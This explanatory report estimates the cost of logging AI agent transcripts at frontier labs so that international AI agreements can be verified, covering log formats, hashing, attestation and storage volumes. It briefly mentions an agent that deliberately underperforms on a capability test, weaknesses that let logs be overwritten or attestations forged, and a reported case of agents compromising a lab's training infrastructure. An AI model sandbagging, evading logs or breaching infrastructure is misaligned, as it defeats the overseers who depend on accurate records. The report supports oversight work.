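# What it costs to log the activity of AI agents at a frontier lab: storage, performance and operations

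## What a log of AI agent activity contains and why its cost matters

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return. The tools are ordinary software, such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. A log of agent activity is the record of this work. It can contain as little as one line per job or as much as every word the model read and wrote.

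Regulators already ask for logs of AI systems in general. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, and a Chinese safety framework calls for operators of large models to log system and user activity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which discusses both, adds that agents need more extensive logging than other systems, because an audit trail has to reconstruct a whole chain of decisions and actions rather than a single output.

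Proposals for international agreements on AI would put logs to a more demanding use. If countries agree to restrict some kinds of AI development, each will want evidence that the others comply, and records from inside data centers are one source of that evidence. But a logging rule that took a fifth of a data center's output would meet far more resistance than one that took a hundredth of a percent.

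### One agent run and the records it leaves

One small, real example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It gives an agent a working setup for training a language model and leaves it to experiment overnight. According to the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. Data Science Dojo breaks this loop into smaller steps, roughly as follows.

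A program called the harness sends the model its instructions, a plain-English file describing what to explore and what constraints to respect. The model replies with a request to read the training code, which is 630 lines long, and the harness sends back the contents. Next the model writes its reasoning (for example, that the learning rate looks too low) and a request to change one line. It then issues the command to start the training run, whose printed output goes to a log file. When the run ends, the model requests the validation score and peak memory use from that file. If the score improved, the agent saves the change in version control; otherwise, it restores the old code.

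Three kinds of record come out of this. The transcript is the ordered record of the run: instructions, model output including reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. A tool output is whatever a tool returns to the agent, such as a file, a test result or a web page. Job metadata are the scheduler and machine records of what ran where, when, on which chips and for whom. Karpathy's setup is small enough to do without a scheduler, but on a lab's cluster the training command would go to one, and the records would look like this:

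| Step | What the model writes | Tool output | Job metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | A request to open the file | All 630 lines | None |
| Edit the code | Reasoning and one new line | A short confirmation | None |
| Launch the job | One command | A job number | Start time, chips, account |
| Read the result | A request for two numbers | Score and peak memory | End time, exit status |
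| Keep or revert | A version-control command | A confirmation | None |

The tool outputs can easily be longer than anything the model writes. The transcript also leaves out the full training output, which is saved in a separate file, so anyone who keeps only the transcript has the final score but no record of how the training run progressed.

Such records have no settled format yet. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose one in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Their format has five kinds of entry: messages, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and system events. It also includes the identity of the model, the version of the code the agent worked on, and counts of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes (about four bytes of English each on average).

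Other designs keep more. TRACE, the auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), saves the complete context that the harness assembles before each model call, the request it sends, and every file change. A researcher can then see exactly what the agent was given at each step. Such a log contains many copies of the same text, because the harness normally resends the earlier part of the transcript to the model at every step. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also keeps the plans it files before running the experiments, and a single program that regenerates the reported numbers without any AI calls.

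All of these are richer than common practice. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and recommends storage that only accepts additions or that reveals tampering. A plain file is good enough for finding bugs but is weak evidence in a dispute, which is the use Birkholz and colleagues have in mind. Their examples include an agent with permission to read files that goes on to modify production systems, and an agent that deliberately underperforms during a capability test.

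### Why proposals for verifying AI agreements call for records

Work on verification borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover runs the data center and must show compliance, and the verifier checks it. In an international agreement, the prover might be a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier might be another government or an international body. A verification scheme has to work even if the prover is lying.

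Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from declarations. Whoever owns or uses large numbers of AI chips would declare, confidentially, what the chips did, including the models, the code, and the training and usage data. The verifier then has four things to establish:

- the declared work really happened as described;
- the declared work complies with the rules;
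- the known data centers did no other large-scale work;
- there are no hidden data centers.

Records can help with the first three but not the fourth, because the verifier gets no records from a hidden data center. The fourth requires other means, such as tracking chips from the factory or protecting whistleblowers.

One of the main checks is replay, which means running a recorded computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result. For a model in use, the verifier would pick some prompts at random, run the same model on them and compare the outputs. This only works if somebody has kept the prompts, which is the simplest reason verification adds to storage costs.

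*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar use of records. Under its scheme, the operator of a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did. For a training run, the registry holds everything needed to repeat it: the data, the settings, the random seed and copies of the model saved along the way. The paper calls this a "training transcript", which is different from the transcript of an agent run. The verifier replays parts of the registered work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets. The operator then subtracts the chip-hours the verifier has confirmed from the total that existed, and argues that the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run.

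Both proposals are aimed at large undertakings, and neither is a plan for logging agents. Baker and colleagues cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and Scher and Thiergart's longest example is a cap on large training runs. The case for agent logs is stronger when an agreement restricts research itself, the subject of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took less computing power than eight H100s (a data center chip made by Nvidia) can supply. An experiment that small would not be noticeable in an account of chip-hours, but if an agent ran it, the transcript would contain the idea, the code and the result.

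Scher also expects that by the time any such agreement takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way. Two of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalog depend directly on records: keeping records and disclosing them on request, and checking models' inputs and outputs for signs of restricted research.

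Lacking good evidence may be expensive too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require a set of chips to be powered off, and continually checked to make sure they stay off, if the available methods cannot give enough assurance about what they are doing.

The proposals differ widely in how much they would record. Scher and Thiergart ask for a registry of chip activity. Baker and colleagues describe several options, from chips that sign a certificate for every piece of work to devices on the network cables that log random samples of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a commitment to everything that enters or leaves the data center.

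### Hashes, confidential computing and attestation

A commitment of this sort uses a hash, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a common procedure, always produces 32 bytes, whether the input is a sentence or a year of transcripts. Changing a single character of the input produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

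The preimage of a hash is the data it was computed from. Suppose the prover gives the verifier the hash of a transcript on the day of the run. A year later the verifier asks for the transcript, computes its hash and compares the two. If they match, the text has not changed since that day. The verifier doesn't have to hold the transcript until then, which suits a prover whose transcript contains trade secrets. But Cankaya and colleagues specify that the prover must store every preimage for as long as the agreement requires. A matching hash also doesn't show that the transcript was accurate when the prover committed to it.

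That gap is one reason for the interest in confidential computing, a hardware mode that encrypts a workload in use and can prove which software is running. Baker and colleagues describe how several parties can inspect a program's code, then hand over encrypted data that only that program, on particular hardware, can open. A verifier could therefore test a prover's model without seeing the model, and the prover would learn nothing about the test.

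The proof is an attestation, a statement signed by hardware about the software loaded on it. It lets a verifier check that the machine had loaded the approved logging program and not a doctored version that omits inconvenient runs. The hardware signs with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracts that key can forge attestations. It is doubtful that current chips are safe against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break existing versions, citing 55 vulnerabilities that Intel counted in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

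### The kinds of cost, and four ways of keeping records

The most obvious cost is storage. Baker and colleagues estimate it at around 0.01% of the cost of running the model on the same data. They assume a model with 70 billion parameters running on H100 chips at $2 an hour, with the data kept for one month on drives that cost $90 for two terabytes. The estimate covers only the drives, leaving out spare copies, staff and any slowdown of the chips.

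Keeping logs for a year instead of a month multiplies the cost of drives by twelve. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs, and the US government's rules for cloud services specify twelve months in active storage plus eighteen in cold storage.

If chips produce fewer tokens per second in confidential-computing mode, the loss affects the data center's most expensive machines whenever the mode is on, regardless of how much data the operator stores. Throughput overhead measures this loss as a share of throughput without the mode.

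The cost of equipment depends on the design. Network devices and a small trusted cluster for replay cost little compared with a large data center. Replacing chips whose security features turn out to be flawed would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Staff also have to run the archive, control who sees it and answer the verifier's requests, and the verifier needs its own inspectors and guards.

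Somebody also has to read the logs, or at least search them. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research tasks, calls manual inspection infeasible for logs of more than 40 million tokens and points to software that helps look for cheating. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read 40 million tokens.

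A data center can keep its records in four basic ways, which it can combine. Full retention keeps the complete content of every record for a set period. With hash commitments, the prover gives the verifier a hash of each record when the record is created, and produces the record itself when the verifier asks for it. With sampling, the parties keep or check only a random share of the records. A summarized log replaces the full transcript with a shorter account of the run, written by a model or a program.

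## How many bytes one agent run produces

The size of an agent run's log depends much more on what the logging software copies than on how much the agent writes. A long run produces one or two megabytes of text, about as much as three novels. The log can take up a hundred times that space if the software saves every request to the model in full, and thousands of times more if it also copies the datasets and trained models the agent worked with.

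The example below is a run of 200 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens of new text. A step is one call to the model plus the tool calls the model requests in its reply. One megabyte (MB) is a million bytes.

### From tokens to bytes

The rule of four bytes per token is fairly accurate for agent records. For *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, the blogger 0xkato used a local server to capture the requests of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first request was 42,980 bytes, or about 9,435 tokens, which is 4.6 bytes per token. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) published 1,170 synthetic transcripts of agents searching for research ideas. They hold 136 million tokens in 553.5 MB, or 4.1 bytes per token.

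Random-looking strings need more tokens than ordinary text of the same length. 0xkato measured 2.2 bytes per token in a test file of artificial markers such as "PAIRED_AGENTS_1000_0001", so a log full of identifiers may average well below four bytes per token. At four bytes per token, the example run's 400,000 tokens of text take up 1.6 MB.

Most of that text comes from tools. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. In nearly all steps, the text sent to the model grew, on average by 1,700 to 1,850 tokens, close to the example's 2,000. The model's own output averaged about 520 tokens a step, and the rest was file contents, command output and the developers' messages.

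Even so, transcripts often lack part of what the tools returned. When a test command printed 10,000 lines, Codex passed only the beginning and the end to the model, which added about 45 KB to the request. At 80 bytes a line, the full output would take 0.8 MB, half as much as all the text in the example. A log that has to contain complete tool outputs must save them separately.

The formatting around each record also takes space. Most agents write JSON, a text format that puts a name next to every value. In Guo's collection, the messages alone come to 92 million tokens. Field names, punctuation, tool definitions and the details of each tool call add another 47%, though the tool call details are content rather than formatting. An allowance of 0.8 MB for formatting is generous for the example run. The fields that Birkholz and colleagues specify for each entry (its type, the time, an identifier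 and a link to the previous entry) need roughly 200 bytes, so 400 entries would take less than 0.1 MB.

Formatting adds many bytes when the software logs the model's reply as it arrives, because models send their output in small fragments, each in its own wrapper. An example in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses more than 60 bytes to deliver three characters. Joining the fragments before saving them avoids this waste.

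Job metadata are tiny by comparison. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) describes a collection of 635,886 public coding-agent sessions from GitHub and records of the machine jobs that ran them. Each job record takes about 150 bytes in a compressed table. Even at 1 KB per record, an agent that launches 20 jobs adds only 20 KB. Regular readings from the chips take more space. Eight GPUs that each report 100 bytes every ten seconds produce about 7 MB a day.

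### Why logging every request grows with the square of the steps

Because the harness resends the conversation at every step, each request is longer than the last. If each step adds *a* tokens, the first request contains *a* tokens, the second 2*a*, the third 3*a*, and so on. After *T* steps, the unique text is *aT* tokens. A log of every request in full contains

*a* + 2*a* + 3*a* + … + *Ta* = *aT*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens.

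The ratio between the two is (*T* + 1)/2. With *a* = 2,000 and four bytes per token, the sizes are:

| Steps | Unique text | Every request in full | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 MB | 10 MB | 25.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 MB | 40 MB | 50.5 |
| 200 | 1.6 MB (400,000 tokens) | 161 MB (40.2 million tokens) | 100.5 |
| 400 | 3.2 MB | 642 MB | 200.5 |

Doubling the length of the run doubles the unique text and roughly quadruples the log. The formula leaves out the instructions and tool definitions that come before work starts. In Codex, these make up most of a 43 KB first request, and sending them 200 times adds less than 9 MB.

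Real usage fits the formula fairly well. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected sent 54.9 billion tokens to the models. Multiplying the average growth per step by the number of steps gives about 0.6 billion tokens of new text, so the models were sent around 90 times as much text as was new. In *Agentic-imodels (2026)*, an AI research agent tried 87 candidate models in one run. It produced or read 1.2 million new tokens, and the system re-read 185.4 million tokens of earlier conversation. At four bytes per token, that is about 5 MB of new text and nearly 750 MB of requests.

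A model can take in only a limited amount of text per call, which limits the squared growth. As the conversation nears this limit, the harness performs compaction, which replaces the conversation with a short summary, and the run continues from there. Suppose this happens every 100 steps, when the context reaches 200,000 tokens, and the summary is short enough to ignore. The full log of the example run is then 81 MB instead of 161 MB. For a run of 1,000 steps, it is about 400 MB instead of 4 GB, compared with 8 MB of unique text. After the first compaction, the log grows in proportion to the number of steps, at about fifty times the unique text.

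Compaction is uncommon, but the sessions that trigger it are large. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. Only 7.8% of sessions triggered compaction, but it affected 44% of all tokens.

### Storing each piece of text once

The simplest remedy is to save only the text that each step adds. Bolin explains that Codex deliberately keeps each old prompt as an exact beginning of the next one, so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. A log can therefore record just the new text and a pointer to the previous request at each step, which brings the example run back to 1.6 MB. OpenAI's API has an option to send requests this way, but as of January 2026 Codex didn't use it, partly to support customers who forbid OpenAI to store their data.

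The method needs care when the conversation changes in some other way. In a compaction test by 0xkato, Codex replaced a large tool result with a summary, and the next request was about 26 KB smaller. Saving only the final request would have lost the original result. The log has to keep the old messages and add the summary as a new entry.

A more general remedy is content-addressed storage. The software cuts a record into blocks, computes a hash of each block and stores the block under that hash. When the same block appears again, the software writes only the hash. This also avoids storing duplicate data from different runs, such as a file that a thousand agents have read.

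The hashes take up space too. If every request in the example listed the 32-byte hashes of all its blocks, with one block per step, the log would contain 20,100 hashes, or 643 KB. If each record instead stored only the hashes of the previous request and the new block, the log would contain 400 hashes, or 13 KB.

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compares how many bytes eight agent frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses, left on disk after running the same tasks. In one test, an agent read a 2 KB status file 200 times. LangGraph, which saves the full history at every step, left 323 MB. Storage for OpenAI's framework, which writes each message once, grew no faster than the number of rounds. The team also replayed a single run, containing 182.7 KB of tool output, through the saving code of seven frameworks. The frameworks stored between 1.03 and 6.86 times that amount,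 so much of the difference did not depend on what the agent did.

Content-addressed storage then made the saved files 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and all 310 files passed the team's restoration checks. In a separate test on six frameworks, the researchers rebuilt the conversation history behind 194 model calls, and all 194 histories matched what the model had received. Several frameworks do not save the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), because it is in the program's code. A log for a verifier would need to include that text as well.

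Sharing blocks makes deletion harder, since the software must check that no other run uses a block before erasing it. Yu and colleagues also point out that matching hashes can reveal that two customers' runs contained the same text.

### How long measured runs are

Much of the published data comes from benchmarks, where runs tend to be short. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and released logs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, about 115,000 per run. By October 2026 the leaderboard's data covered 29,923 runs and 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability (2026)*. The runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable (2026)* averaged 28 steps on a software benchmark, 33 on a command-line benchmark and 10 on a biology benchmark, with a maximum of 200.

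Everyday sessions vary much more. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, half of all sessions had no more than 15 steps that followed a tool result. One in ten had more than 135, and one in a hundred had more than 1,107. A run of 200 steps is therefore long but not exceptional. Most of the figures below are averages per run or session, and a session can contain several requests from the same user:

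| Source | Runs or sessions | Length | Tokens | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | 21,730 | not given | 115,000 in model calls | not given |
| Richards and colleagues | 635,886 | 46 tool calls | not given | 99 KB, compressed |
| Guo | 1,170 | 104 tool calls | 116,000, each counted once | 473 KB |
| Liu and colleagues | 13.5 million | 41 model calls (median 15) | 1.2 to 2.4 million sent, depending on the day | not given |
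| Zhu and colleagues | 4,265 | 84 steps | 12.9 million sent | not given |
| *Agentic-imodels* | 1 | 87 models tried | 1.2 million new, 185 million re-read | not given |

The token counts differ so much partly because some include re-sent context and others don't. Compression may explain most of the difference in file sizes. Richards and colleagues store their logs in Parquet, a compressed table format that made Guo's data 4.5 times smaller. If the same ratio applies, an average GitHub session is about 450 KB uncompressed, almost the same as one of Guo's research transcripts.

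Newer collections contain longer sessions than the benchmarks do. *SWE-chat (2026)* has almost 18,000 coding sessions with 2 million tool calls, an average of more than 110 per session. The second release of the SyFI TraceLab data has 8,058 sessions, which sent an average of 14 million tokens each, up from 12.9 million in the first release. Most of these sessions still had a developer at the keyboard. A run in which an agent does research on its own overnight is probably more like the one in *Agentic-imodels*.

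The size of a single run is hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. Yu and colleagues found an even wider spread between systems. On the same benchmark, 108 systems exported from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB per problem, with no detectable link to how many problems they solved.

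Storage planning should use the mean, since a few huge runs can take up most of the space. In one company's system for preparing supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 KB on disk, but one task in ten left more than 81 MB.

### What compression saves

Ordinary compression programs replace repeated strings with short pointers. They shrank Guo's transcripts from 553.5 MB to 92.2 MB, a factor of six, partly because each transcript repeats the same field names and seven tool definitions. A single file of prose or source code usually shrinks by a factor of three to five.

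Logs compress far better when they contain many duplicates. Yu and colleagues measured ratios from 14 to 136 with zstd, a widely used compression program. The highest ratio came from LangGraph, which had stored each byte almost 13 times on average. Their test documents were synthetic, so real logs may compress less.

Compression can remove much of the duplication caused by re-sent context if the program searches for repeats over a long enough stretch of data (128 MB in this test). But the machines must still write and move all the duplicates first, and reading one message may require unpacking the whole archive. For LangGraph, the archive took about 0.04 MB per task. A content-addressed store took 0.5 MB, but software can fetch its blocks one at a time.

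Encrypted text hardly compresses. Codex and Claude Code save the model's reasoning on the user's machine only in encrypted form. A lab that runs its own models has the readable version and should compress it before encrypting it.

A log can also store tokens as numbers instead of text. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens needs 18 bits, or 2.25 bytes, per token, which reduces the example run to 0.9 MB. This saves less space than compression, but it preserves the exact token sequence the model used. An exact replay needs that sequence, and the text alone may not identify it because the same sentence can correspond to several token sequences.

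Language models can compress text further. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an encoder can store a very likely token in a fraction of a bit. If the average were one bit per token, which is optimistic, the example's 400,000 tokens would fit into 50 KB, compared with about 270 KB after sixfold compression.

But to recover the text, the same model has to run through all the tokens in order. On a GPU that handles 2,000 tokens a second, this takes 200 seconds and costs about 11 cents at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume. At their price for drives, the space saved is worth about a thousandth of a cent. Recovery can also fail if the model's calculations differ even slightly from the original, for instance after a software update. Ordinary compression is therefore the better choice for an archive of agent logs.

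### Images, files and trained models

The larger items in a log are usually things the agent used or made. The sizes below are based on assumed round numbers, except for the screenshot size, which comes from a test image of 1600 by 1600 pixels that Codex converted into 71,666 characters of text. That image was a smooth color gradient, so a real screenshot would probably take more characters.

| Item | Assumption | Size | Multiple of the run's text |
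|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | One per step, 72 KB each | 14 MB | 9 |
| Small trained model | 100 million parameters, 2 bytes each | 200 MB | 125 |
| Container snapshot | Operating system, software and code | 5 GB | 3,000 |
| Large trained model | 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 90,000 |
| Training dataset | 1 trillion tokens, 4 bytes each | 4 TB | 2.5 million |

A container snapshot is a saved copy of the software environment in which the agent worked. Each entry for a trained model covers one checkpoint, a copy of the model at one moment. A checkpoint that can be used to resume training is several times larger because it includes the optimizer's running averages. If the harness resent all earlier screenshots at every step, a log of full requests would also grow with the square of the number of steps, reaching 1.4 GB.

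A log can often store a hash of such an item and a reference to the original instead of a full copy. This works if somebody keeps the original unchanged for as long as the log exists and the verifier can access it.

Code under version control meets these conditions easily. In the format from Birkholz and colleagues, the reference takes a few dozen bytes. Container snapshots also suit this approach, because many runs start from the same one. If a thousand runs each copied a 5 GB environment, they would need 5 TB of storage. With references, they would need one 5 GB copy, 32 KB of hashes and the files each run changed.

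The log must keep a copy of what the agent received from web pages and live databases, since the same request may return something else tomorrow. It must also keep the model's own output, which Yu and colleagues class as generally impossible to regenerate. A lab that logs only references to public datasets should keep one copy of each dataset, because the host could withdraw it.

A lab can also keep only what it needs to repeat a model's training, rather than the model itself. At the prices Baker and colleagues use, repeating a five-minute experiment on one GPU costs about 17 cents, while storing the 200 MB model it produces costs about 1 cent. Retraining is therefore cheaper only if the verifier asks for fewer than about one model in twenty. Retraining must also produce exactly the same bytes for the hash to match, and it does not always do so on GPUs because the order in which they add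 numbers can vary between runs.

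## The data volume of a whole frontier lab

In August 2026, the agents working for a frontier lab's researchers probably read and wrote less than a terabyte of new text a day. A log of everything that a large data center's models write could be thousands of times larger, partly because it would also cover customers and partly because some formats spend 200 bytes on a four-byte token. (A terabyte, or TB, is a million megabytes, and a petabyte, or PB, is a thousand terabytes.)

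Labs do not publish the size of their logs, but it can be estimated either from what researchers spend on agents or from how many tokens a data center's chips can produce.

### What researchers spend on agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the company's internal use of coding agents at API prices, the prices an outside customer would pay. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most of their agent use.

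Converting dollars into tokens requires three prices. Fresh input is text the model has not processed before. Cached input is re-sent context, which costs less because the provider can reuse its earlier computation. Output, the text the model writes, costs the most. A profile of Codex by Amplifying lists the rates for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, as 125 credits per million tokens for fresh input, 12.5 for cached input and 750 for output.

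The mix of token types matters as much as their prices. *State of AI coding spend*, which covers 800 developers and $2.3 million of usage, found that agents mostly reread text they have already processed. The table below combines its token counts with GPT-5.5's price ratios, assuming that a million tokens of fresh input cost $5.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Price per million | Cost within a million mixed tokens |
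|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 94.8% | $0.50 | $0.47 |
| Fresh input saved to the cache | 4.2% | $5 | $0.21 |
| Other fresh input | 0.8% | $5 | $0.04 |
| Output | 0.2% | $30 | $0.06 |
| All tokens | 100% | | $0.78 |

At 78 cents per million, $600 buys about 765 million tokens, or 3 GB of text. The model wrote only 1.5 million of those tokens, about 6 MB.

The result depends heavily on the share of tokens that come from the cache. If that share were only 80%, with the same small share of output and the rest fresh input, a million tokens would cost $1.45. The same bill would then buy about half as many tokens but twice as much fresh input. Most developers in the sample used Anthropic's Claude rather than Codex, so the mix at OpenAI may differ.

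A real bill gives similar prices. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a month in which three people ran about 100 Codex agents on an open-source project. The agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request. The $1.3 million bill works out to $2.16 per million tokens in Codex's Fast Mode, which costs extra. The project's creator, Peter Steinberger, estimated that the bill would have been around $300,000 without Fast Mode, or about 50 cents per million. A round price of $1 per million is therefore reasonable.

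Estimating the lab's total requires the mean, which is well above the median when a few people do most of the spending. OpenAI's two figures imply that a tenth of researchers spend at least $7,000 and another 40% spend at least $600, so the mean is at least $940 even if everybody else spends nothing. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, as incomes and other very uneven quantities often do, the mean is about $3,800.

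Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who each use an average of $2,000 worth of tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, that is 2 trillion tokens a day. Logging software that saves every request in full would store 8 TB a day, or 2.9 PB a year.

Storing each piece of text only once greatly reduces this volume. In the table, fresh input and output make up 5.2% of tokens. The true share of new text is probably lower, because cache entries expire and the provider then processes the same text again as fresh input. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, about one token in 90 was new. At these two shares, the example lab would store 22 to 104 billion new tokens a day, or 90 to 420 GB. That adds up to 32 to 152 TB a year, and six 28 TB hard drives would hold the larger amount.

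### Checking the estimate against Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has also measured this volume by estimating how long its employees would need to read everything their agents write (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). A week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 424 hours in engineering and research (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*).

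Reversing the calculation, which assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, gives about 8.5 million tokens a week written by each engineer or researcher's agents, or 1.7 million per working day. In the example lab, output is 0.2% of the 2 billion tokens per researcher per day, or 4 million. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.4, which is close for numbers from different companies. Anthropic's figure also excludes agents that run without an employee in the session.

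The department figures also suggest that most of the text comes from technical staff. An engineer or researcher generates about ten times as much as someone in finance and 35 times as much as someone in marketing. Logging only technical staff would miss little of the volume, although it could miss a researcher who worked through a colleague's account.

Both companies also publish the hours their agents work, but hours are a poor guide to storage because spending per agent-hour varies. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 agent-hours per researcher per day. Average spending was at least $940 per researcher per day, so each agent-hour cost at least $38. Steinberger's agents cost about $18 an hour each in Fast Mode if all 100 ran 24 hours a day.

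At Anthropic, agents worked six hours for every hour of employees' time, and 19 in the research organization, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The count includes time spent running tools and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. If the ratio of 19 applied to all engineers and researchers, their agents would write about 11,000 tokens per agent-hour, or three a second. A model can write that much in a few minutes. Most of an agent-hour must go to other things, such as running tests, so a storage plan should start from tokens rather than agent-hours.

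The logging software may not need to cover many tools. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens generated inside the company each week. Such a lab could capture nearly all of its employees' AI use by logging one harness, as long as researchers could not easily switch to another.

### What the chips can produce

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, whose proposal covers everything entering or leaving a data center, start from the hardware instead. They assume a data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They base the speed on a figure from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported about 14,800 tokens a second for a machine with eight GPUs, or 1,850 per GPU. The calculations that follow use this data center as their reference.

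Together the GPUs produce 200 million tokens a second. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the annual total is 6.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens.

The volume becomes so large because chat services often stream each token in its own JSON message, for which Cankaya and colleagues allow 200 bytes. That gives 1,260 PB a year, or about 40 GB a second. They count the whole message because their hashes cover the data exactly as it leaves the building.

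About 196 of the 200 bytes are wrapping. Putting several tokens into each message spreads that cost:

| Tokens per message | Bytes per token | Volume per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,260 PB |
| 10 | 23.6 | 149 PB |
| 100 | 6.0 | 38 PB |
| Plain text, no wrapping | 4 | 25 PB |

Plain text therefore takes up one-fiftieth of the headline figure. Cankaya and colleagues call their number a pessimistic upper bound and note that software could probably rebuild the messages from the tokens and a set of rules. The prover could then store about 25 PB a year and still account for every byte that left the building.

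### Why inputs are not negligible

The 1,260 PB excludes prompts, which would add about 500 PB a year, or 40% of the wrapped output, at four bytes per token. This assumes 20 input tokens for every output token, so each output token takes 200 bytes with its wrapping and its share of the prompt takes 80. Cankaya and colleagues consider prompts negligible, arguing that even at this ratio the wrapping makes replies about ten times larger than prompts in bytes. But their comparison of 200 bytes with 20 allows only one byte per input token.

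Without the wrapping, the same prompts are 20 times larger than the replies. The assumption works best for chat, where a person types a short question and gets a long, streamed answer.

Agents differ greatly from this pattern. In *State of AI coding spend*, an agent reread about 406 tokens of cached context for each token it wrote. At four bytes per token, that is more than 1,600 bytes of re-sent context per output token, eight times the size of the wrapped message. If the whole reference data center ran at this ratio and its operator saved every request in full, re-sent context alone would take up about 10,000 PB a year.

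Storing each text once removes the repetition, but the new input still has to be stored. In the sessions from Zhu and colleagues, each step added about 1,775 tokens. The model wrote about 520 of them, and the rest was new input. At that ratio, 25 PB of output comes with 61 PB of new input, for a total of 86 PB.

The 86 PB estimate may also be too high. DeepSeek's speed is for machines that only generate output, while other machines process the input. A data center full of agents would need many of its chips to process input, leaving fewer to generate output. It would probably also run larger and slower models. If a GPU generates 2,000 tokens a second and costs $2 an hour, as Baker and colleagues assume, a million output tokens cost 28 cents to produce. The price assumed above for a frontier model is $30. Profit explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

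### Comparing usage with capacity

The capacity estimate is more than 4,000 times the usage estimate when both count only output tokens. The capacity estimate is 17 trillion output tokens a day, while the example lab's researchers receive about 4 billion. The total usage estimate of 2 trillion tokens a day is closer to the capacity figure, but it consists almost entirely of re-sent context.

At the reference speed, 23 GPUs could generate those 4 billion tokens. But the researchers' daily usage is worth $2 million at API prices, which would rent almost 42,000 GPUs for the day at $2 an hour each. The number of chips that serve the researchers must lie between these figures, because API prices include a profit and the 23 GPUs would have no capacity left to process input. A lab could therefore devote a large share of its chips to research agents and still produce much less text to store than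 the capacity estimate implies.

The remaining chips serve customers, train models and run experiments. Knowing the split between these uses would narrow the estimate a great deal, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making it public.

Which estimate applies depends on what the rule requires. An agreement that restricts AI research might require logs only of agents working for the lab's own staff, in which case the usage estimate is the better guide. Because a forbidden experiment could be disguised as customer traffic, a verifier who wants to rule out hidden work must account for all the chips and therefore needs the capacity estimate.

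### Training rollouts

Neither researchers' spending nor customer traffic includes rollouts, the runs a model performs during reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful behavior more likely. When the tasks involve tools, each rollout is an agent run with its own transcript.

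Labs have good reasons to log training rollouts as well as the sessions that researchers start. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs containers for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Someone investigating such an incident would want both sets of logs.

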